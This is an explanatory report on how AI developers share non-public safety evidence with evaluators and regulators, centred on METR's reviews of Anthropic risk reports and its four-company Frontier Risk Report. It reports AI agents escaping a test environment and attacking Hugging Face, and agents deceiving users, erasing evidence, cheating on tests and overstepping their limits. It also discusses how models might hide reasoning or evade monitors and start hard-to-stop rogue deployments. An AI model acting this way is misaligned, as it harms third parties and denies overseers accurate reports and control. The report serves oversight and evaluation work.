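# Confidential safety disclosure from AI developers to regulators and independent evaluators

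## What developers know that outsiders do not

In confidential safety disclosure, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give outside bodies non-public information about the risks of their models, on terms that limit how far the information spreads. It covers test results, records of how staff use models inside the company, accounts of incidents and descriptions of safeguards. Only some of this later reaches the public, in edited form.

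Developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developers and government that test models or examine a developer's safety evidence. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and Apollo Research is another. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar technical work for the state but cannot force a company to hand over a model. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, act under statute. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

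### Why the developer holds the evidence

Once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can learn about it without the company's help, through customer complaints, researchers' experiments and competitors' comparisons. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that none of these signals exist for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without any public release. A regulator cannot independently work out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The problem is circular, because the regulator needs this information to know where to look for it. Under one federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, US officials could demand code, data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

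A lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how much developers know that outsiders do not. In July 2026 a large group of the company's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. California sued OpenAI that November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set of incidents. The number is higher than OpenAI had told the public or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and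 that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

However, developers may not have looked at the evidence they hold. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it learned that its agents were out of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

### Four categories of undisclosed information

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list covers models that developers use internally and is based on the research literature and what companies already publish. It is a proposal for what companies should disclose, and nobody has an inventory of what they actually hold, but it is an adequate guide to the kinds of information outsiders lack.

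Under their definition, a model is internal if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Kwon and Casper count only systems that nobody outside the company can access. The wider definition is more useful here because outsiders learn very little from a model's release about how much freedom the developer gives it inside the company.

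Developers know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do and how far those models surpass the ones on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report, a document in which a developer presents evidence and arguments about how much risk its models pose. Model 2 appeared to be stronger than the company's best released model, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how such models score on public benchmarks of AI research and software engineering, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running them. The computing share matters because a model that gets more computing time per problem can perform much better than its training alone would suggest. Developers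 do not always know their models' capabilities well themselves. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detect gains in capability.

Usage covers the tasks a model does and how closely people watch it. Anthropic has said publicly that its staff use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not made generally available, heavily for coding, data generation and other work by agents. An outsider trying to judge the risk would also want to know whether the model typically runs for minutes or for days before a human steers it, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues put the review figure among the four disclosures they would ask for first, and think providing it would place little burden on a developer. They add that a later version might also count the defects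 found in review, though this data could expose gaps in oversight and may belong in private summaries to regulators.

Safety mitigations are the filters, monitors and controls around a model, along with the record of how well they withstood attack. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges between its contractors and its models with the bioweapon filters switched off. The public learned of this from the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone testing Anthropic's public products during those months presumably could not have noticed.

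Governance covers the rules on who may use a model and for what, how staff raise concerns, and what the company does after something goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues include incident records in this category, so OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control belongs here. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights another example from Anthropic's August disclosures, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

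### What a system card contains and omits

The main public document about a model is its system card, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. A typical card includes capability test results, intended uses, safeguards, and some information about internal governance. Because the card covers one released model, it can easily omit work that did not feed into that model. Charnock and colleagues give ongoing AI research and evaluation by internal models as examples. A model that stays inside the company may never get a card.

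Even a careful reader may be unable to judge a risk from a system card that covers it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's published biological tests for o1-preview, a 2024 model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and did not know whether OpenAI could tell either.

Risk reports go further. Anthropic's February 2026 report has sections on how the company monitors its staff's use of its coding agent and how it protects the model from theft. It also has an appendix listed in the table of contents only as "Appendix redacted". Readers cannot check most of what such a report contains. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their own proposal, since a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside has the access to contradict it.

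### Why a check at release comes late

Outsiders have done most of their safety testing just before a model's public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why that timing does not work for AI models as it does for cars and toys, which are mainly dangerous to the customer. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model with aims its makers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while it is still in training. A pre-launch test does little about these risks if staff have already been using the model for months.

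In 2025, harm from unreleased models was largely a forecast. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models in a test environment, so changing their release date would not have affected it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, on the general point: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

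Internal versions of a model can also be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use for research, and internal agents with permission to modify experimental code or launch training runs. They add that internal systems change continuously, with no launch to prompt a new assessment. Developers also use these systems to build the next generation, so choices that outsiders cannot see affect the models the public eventually gets.

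It is hard to say how far ahead the internal models are, because accounts of them are largely anonymous and nobody outside the companies can confirm them. In November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays the claim that some unreleased models are far more capable than anything public. Anthropic did not dispute that unreleased models can be unsafe, and its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

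METR still regards testing before release as necessary. Its recommendation was to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have four main reasons to keep safety information private: security, trade secrets, legal exposure and reputation. These reasons differ a good deal in whom they protect.

Of the reasons for withholding information, security has the strongest claim to serve the public. A detailed description of a monitoring system helps attackers evade it, and could help a misaligned model do the same. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can generally discuss without exposing a weakness, from the specific safeguards that catch violations, which it often cannot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, warns in its *Issue Brief*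 that reports on biological safety tests may draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and so increase the risk the tests are meant to measure. METR, which generally argues for openness, accepts that a developer need not announce a dangerous capability immediately, just as a researcher who finds a software flaw does not publish it before anyone can fix it.

Trade secrets mostly protect the company. Competitors would learn about a developer's strategy from details of how it divides its computing power, or where in the training process it uses its own models. The one partial exception is that if a developer revealed it was moving a large share of its computing power into automated AI research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own, and the public has some interest in avoiding that race. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators privately, or to third parties under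 non-disclosure agreements.

The California case shows why companies worry about legal exposure. KPBS notes that the state built its claims partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Companies also worry about their reputations, since admitting to weak safeguards or loosely supervised agents invites criticism. Secrecy for either reason mainly protects the company. The best public-interest argument for it is indirect. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that must publish whatever it finds may choose not to examine its own practices too closely.

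Official statements mention only the more respectable reasons for withholding information. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit to justify it. Sixteen companies had accepted nearly the same two exceptions in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025). They also agreed that they should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. Neither statement mentions legal exposure or reputation. Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether these played a part, but Anthropic asks reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

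### How outside access developed

Outside access began informally in 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR has since insisted that this not be called an audit, because it worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and in OpenAI's case could neither train the model further nor test the final version. In 2024 critics complained that even this arrangement seemed to have lapsed, and that evaluators had little real access to models before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. In June 2025 METR also set out its views on the information outsiders need in *What should companies share about risks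 from frontier AI models?*, and in October it published a review of an Anthropic risk report that it had read unredacted. During 2026 four developers gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and conversations with engineers among the things these evaluators may receive. Access has not widened everywhere; in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

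The channels now in use differ in whether a developer can refuse and in who controls what the public sees.

| Channel | Who receives the information | Voluntary for the developer? | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of unredacted documents | An independent evaluator, such as METR | Yes | The developer redacts its own report; the evaluator publishes a separate review |
| Assessment across several companies | METR | Yes, with a silent exit (a right to leave without public notice) | METR publishes, after discussing redactions with the companies |
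| Embedded assessment, with access much like an employee's | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | Yes | The evaluators report publicly, under their agreements with the developer |
| Government testing | The UK and US institutes | Yes | The institute and the developer, by agreement |
| Reports required by law | California's Office of Emergency Services, the EU AI Office and, from 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services | No | The law sets the limits; the developer may publish a redacted version |

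## Outside review of a developer's unredacted documents

The simplest confidential channel is a document review. The developer and the evaluator sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer shares the full text of a report that it plans to publish in redacted form. The evaluator asks questions and drafts a review, which the developer checks for confidential information. The developer then publishes the redacted report, and the evaluator publishes its review. METR reviewed three Anthropic documents this way between October 2025 and May 2026 and described each step of the process.

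### The pilot review, step by step

The first document was a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe by acting on aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft showing the proposed redactions and their replacement text. Anthropic and METR talked in a shared Slack channel.

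Besides the report, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5 that summer. The developer says whether it can confirm each statement on the checklist and briefly explains its answer. Most of the statements concern things that outsiders could not discover by testing. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in any way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. Several statements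 dealt with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators read this text for signs of deception, so they need to know whether training has taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it was holding back nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

These assurances depend on the company being honest and knowing the answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's responses. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the completed checklist, which gave anyone who knew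 an answer was wrong a chance to object.

The most useful result of the review was a correction to Anthropic's initial claim that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. This mattered because the report relied partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may simply learn to stop writing them down. METR does not suggest that anyone had concealed the problem, and it seems that nobody had looked hard enough until METR asked. Anthropic revised sections of the report and later published information on the subject in another model's system card.

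METR also asked Anthropic about the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic responded to all of these questions, but METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. Both documents changed during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9.

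### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as the argument. METR assessed how much text Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the removed text was material to METR's disagreements.

In the pilot, Anthropic redacted text about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. It cited misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, the two grounds it still uses. METR agreed that the redactions fit those grounds and thought the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

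Some of the removed material did affect METR's conclusions. METR accepted that the report's argument held for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and in doing so relied on non-public details about the size of the step up to Opus 4 and the difference between the two models. It recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final version describes the kind of evidence METR saw, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence implied.

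Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving a reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found small faults in these reasons. Anthropic had removed four passages for "intellectual property protection", but one of them contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Readers of the public version could not have caught this error. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

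This check applies only to text that the developer wrote and then removed, so a developer can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document from the start. METR had learned things in private correspondence that the Opus 4.6 report does not mention, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit them. The gap was larger in the third document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. METR reviewed that report's section on automated R&D, meaning research and development that AI carries out in place of people. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring results and a staff survey.

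### Where METR disagreed

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. Its objections were to the evidence and reasoning, and they grew more serious over time.

In the pilot, METR mainly worried that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost instinctively, without stating them in its chain of thought. It considered this unlikely, given how limited the model was. With Opus 4.6, METR had two major objections. The first concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for hidden harmful goals. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

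The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Depending on that evidence is a problem for a safety review, since it doesn't exist before a release.

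Private information sometimes eased a particular concern but lowered METR's trust in the report. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

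The staff survey best shows what access can uncover and how easily a reviewer can miss something. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In March 2026 METR pointed out that five of them had first answered differently, with three calling it likely and two thinking it already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. During the review of the automated R&D section, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five, whom it had counted as a "no", had never directly answered the question. METR had asked more than two dozen questions in a review without catching the miscount, and had repeated it.

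The survey had other weaknesses that the public could not see, because Anthropic had shared the questions only in correspondence. The lowest answer option was "<50% chance", which METR noted could mean anything from 0 to 50%. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers. METR also objected to Anthropic's argument from the survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could still speed up progress dramatically if it ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

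METR (2026) found the evidence in the section inadequate and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone. METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field led it to accept that the risk was very low.

METR wrote two versions of both 2026 reviews because Anthropic changed its reports in response to METR's drafts. METR sent its draft on Opus 4.6 on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. METR (2026) still recommends the earlier version because it covers the report as METR first received it. Someone who read only the later version would get too favourable an impression of Anthropic's unaided work. For the automated R&D section, METR removed two objections because it expected Anthropic to fix the text. It promised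 another review if the published changes differed in important ways from what it expected.

### The developer's approval

The developer has the most power over a review just before publication. Anthropic checked METR's pilot review and changed nothing. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaks, not approving METR's conclusions. In 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto both reviews. It made little use of this right. METR reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's and made no redactions to the review of the automated R&D section. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

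Anthropic let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which counts in its favour. But METR never rejected a main conclusion in these reviews, so they don't show whether Anthropic would use its veto in that hardest case.

METR's GPT-5 evaluation of August 2025 mainly tested the model itself, but OpenAI also reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the cuts: details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers learned a little more from the Anthropic pilot because METR could publish the checklist, though not the answers.

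OpenAI published its general terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). The company says it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is the looser standard, since a company that dislikes a judgement about risk can often dispute the facts behind it. The contract excerpts in the post define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs, whatever the assessor produces by using them, and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets.

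The legal terms of a review can be much stricter than the working relationship. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in June 2026, METR (2026) reported the same informal understanding that it had with Anthropic and said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

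Payment could also influence assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept free model access and usage, which it also needs for its research.

### Protecting what the evaluator receives

A developer that hands over an unredacted document also has to trust the evaluator's security. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and begins document and channel names with the level. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its maker as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New staff practise answering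 awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks. For example, a room-booking screen can reveal meeting titles, and denying that METR has access to one model helps a listener guess which model it does have.

Secrecy restricts what evaluators can tell the public even outside their formal reports. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. Except in official communication, they should avoid broad statements such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. So the outsiders who know most about unreleased models often cannot correct mistaken public claims about those models.

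In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key to a developer's public models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many credits, and because the developer had provided them free, so no bill arrived.

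The May incident came closer to the material that developers worry about. Hackers who may have been seeking access to advanced models began a sustained, systematic campaign of probing METR's public systems. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive material, but someone had accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. METR took the vulnerable service down at the start of the attack and restored it a few days later without spotting the flaw, which an independent security researcher eventually reported.

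METR and its security consultants believe the attackers never obtained sensitive data in either incident. METR had kept its most sensitive category, which includes training methods, release dates and developers' internal incidents, behind separate barriers. Those barriers protect the data only if staff file it correctly, and in May some of it was in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

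There is no agreed standard against which a developer could judge such precautions. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to lay the groundwork for one at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI developers, and had funding from Google. They list seven security risks of outside access:

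- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

METR's March incident was a case of stolen credentials, and the May one was accidental exposure.

Hurel and colleagues also describe three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read basic documentation. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect the model's internal workings and receives the design rationale, internal test findings and security architecture. A document review does not fit neatly into these levels. The reviewer never holds the model and so cannot lose it, but an unredacted report may contain some of the documents provided at the highest level.

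In their view, developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They propose shared definitions of access levels and shared security standards, with each safeguard assigned to the developer, the evaluator or both. Many of the principles are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as giving people access only to what they need and for a limited time. METR's silos already follow the need-to-know principle, which suggests that new techniques are needed less than an agreed way for a developer to confirm that an evaluator uses the existing ones.

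### A case the developer builds

The main limit of a document review is that the reviewer judges an argument the developer chose and built, and better security would not change that. Anthropic defined sabotage risk, picked the ways it might arise and selected the evidence. METR could ask for more, and often got it, but its questions started from Anthropic's text.

A change between the two sabotage reports illustrates the problem. In the pilot report, Anthropic's conclusion about future models depended on several conditions, including that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Such a company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and METR's updated review still included the objection. METR knew what to look for because it had read the earlier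 report, an advantage a first-time reviewer would not have had.

The developer also has much influence over which documents outsiders review. METR examined one section of the February 2026 risk report, but not those on chemical and biological weapons, where it lacks expertise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so, according to Zvi.

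A reviewer who works from documents and a test version of the model also cannot answer some questions. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might show less bad behaviour only because they had learned to avoid the developer's monitors, and that distinguishing this from a real improvement would take deep access to internal systems. In early 2026, METR had already tried a different arrangement with four companies, in which it wrote the risk assessment itself.

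## An assessment of four companies from private evidence

On 19 May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, the results of a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR private evidence about the AI agents it used internally. METR used this evidence to judge whether the agents could start running without anyone's permission, and how hard they would then be to stop. The findings cover the period from 16 February to 16 March.

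The plan dates from the previous year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the GPT-5 evaluation that summer inspired METR to extend risk assessment to the whole industry. METR would assess each developer as an organisation at regular intervals and combine the results into a public judgement about all of them. It hoped to raise about $5 million for the work in 2026. Assessing a company instead of a single model also means that the evaluator's schedule does not depend on release dates.

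### How the exercise worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how quickly AI was improving, and how staff used and monitored it. METR tested these models and some public ones, and drew on system cards and published research. It also used the findings of a METR researcher who had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately.

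METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report, sending all four companies a near-final draft a week before publication. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

So a company controlled which private facts about itself were published but could not veto METR's conclusions. In the Anthropic document reviews of the same spring, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text. Control over evidence is hard to separate completely from control over conclusions, since a conclusion persuades fewer people if the company has removed the best evidence for it. METR reported that this was not a serious problem in the pilot because, except where it noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing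 important to its conclusions.

The new terms did not become standard straight away. In June, OpenAI could still block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they depended on private information.

### What the companies revealed

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). Private information contributed to all three.

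The evidence on means came partly from what companies told METR about their internal use of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it wrote for its supporters, describes agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as it is when rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

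METR compared these accounts with its own tests, which consisted of six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. Outsiders could run tests like these on public models, but they could not have found out how the best internal models performed or whether staff gave agents this kind of work.

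To assess motive, METR relied heavily on incidents from public documents, cheating in its own tests, and private reports from companies. It rated each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach was how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had asked for or allowed, for example by breaking out of a sealed test environment. Deceptiveness covered lying to users, erasing evidence and other steps to avoid detection.

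METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of these actions were egregious, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. These findings give the public a more specific picture than a few alarming anecdotes would. They are also more reassuring in one respect, because an agent that cheats to pass a test is not obviously trying to escape, although the cheating is a problem for anyone who relies on the result.

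METR gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. This made real incidents, including private ones, more valuable, but it also made the assessment more dependent on the companies, which could report only the incidents they had noticed and were willing to share. California's later allegations against OpenAI suggest that a company's full record can be long. METR also treated a lack of evidence as informative in some cases. Finding no evidence means more when the evaluator has good access, but it still means little if nobody at the company was looking for any.

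The companies described their monitoring systems to METR and told it about cases in which a model's written reasoning had been misleading. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality.

The companies also gave METR information about how their models work that system cards would not normally include. This information showed that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of dependent reasoning steps without writing them down. A model planning something complicated would therefore produce written reasoning that a monitor could read. METR's experiments in 2025 had already suggested that monitors with access to a model's reasoning work well when the model needs to reason to do the task. In the pilot, METR also measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

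This is good news for monitoring only if the written reasoning is honest. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained it to look legible, but a sincere statement about intent cannot rule out a side effect that a company's researchers have missed, as Anthropic's correction during its first document review had shown.

The private information about the pace of progress led METR to expect that agents would soon be able to start rogue deployments that were substantially harder to shut down. METR stated this forecast only in general terms in its public summary. In November, it gave its first detailed estimate of the pace inside one of these companies.

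### What METR concluded

METR defined a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

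The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company knowing there is something to investigate. According to California, OpenAI learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. The attack came about four months after the assessment window and involved experimental models, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about February and March. But it suggests that the period before anyone investigates deserves as much attention as the shutdown.

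METR described the report to its supporters as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but it was praising its own work in a document partly meant to please donors. METR also said that the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This more specific claim is easier to accept, because seeing the internal models, the incidents and the monitoring together helps in judging agents inside companies.

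### What METR gave up

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The largest concession was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its private information. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could in principle have learned what METR thought of it and then withdrawn.

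Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI evidently stayed in the exercise, but readers cannot know whether another company started it and dropped out. If companies with bad findings are more likely to leave, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole, and outsiders will be unable to correct for it. However, a company joining an untried process might reasonably worry that a public withdrawal would look like an admission of guilt. METR let companies leave silently partly to protect its working relationships with them. This option may also have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, though the result doesn't show whether they would have joined without it.

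The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. In the first Anthropic review, by contrast, readers could see where every redaction was. A reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* with a different question from METR's would not know what relevant evidence the companies had removed.

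METR also contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason to. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Some of this is ordinary editing, since authors routinely cut weak claims that don't matter to the argument. But the restraint METR described applied to unflattering claims, so it would make the companies look slightly better than the full evidence did. The lack of comparisons is a bigger problem. METR found that monitoring varied in quality, which is useful for judging the industry but much less useful to a regulator deciding which company to inspect. Without names, the finding also puts little pressure on the company with the worst monitoring, though naming that company might have ended its participation.

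### Who needs whom

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these concessions. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could replicate, and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public receive. This defence seems sound for the main conclusion. METR chose the words, no company could veto them, and a company would be unlikely to write that its own agents could plausibly go rogue. The defence is weaker for the picture of each company, where METR may be silent on a point because it found nothing, because the company objected, or because METR decided not to press it.

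In an unsigned comment under METR's summary, a reader made the opposing case. The reader considered METR's work important but thought its account of the process described the limits of voluntary evaluation, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

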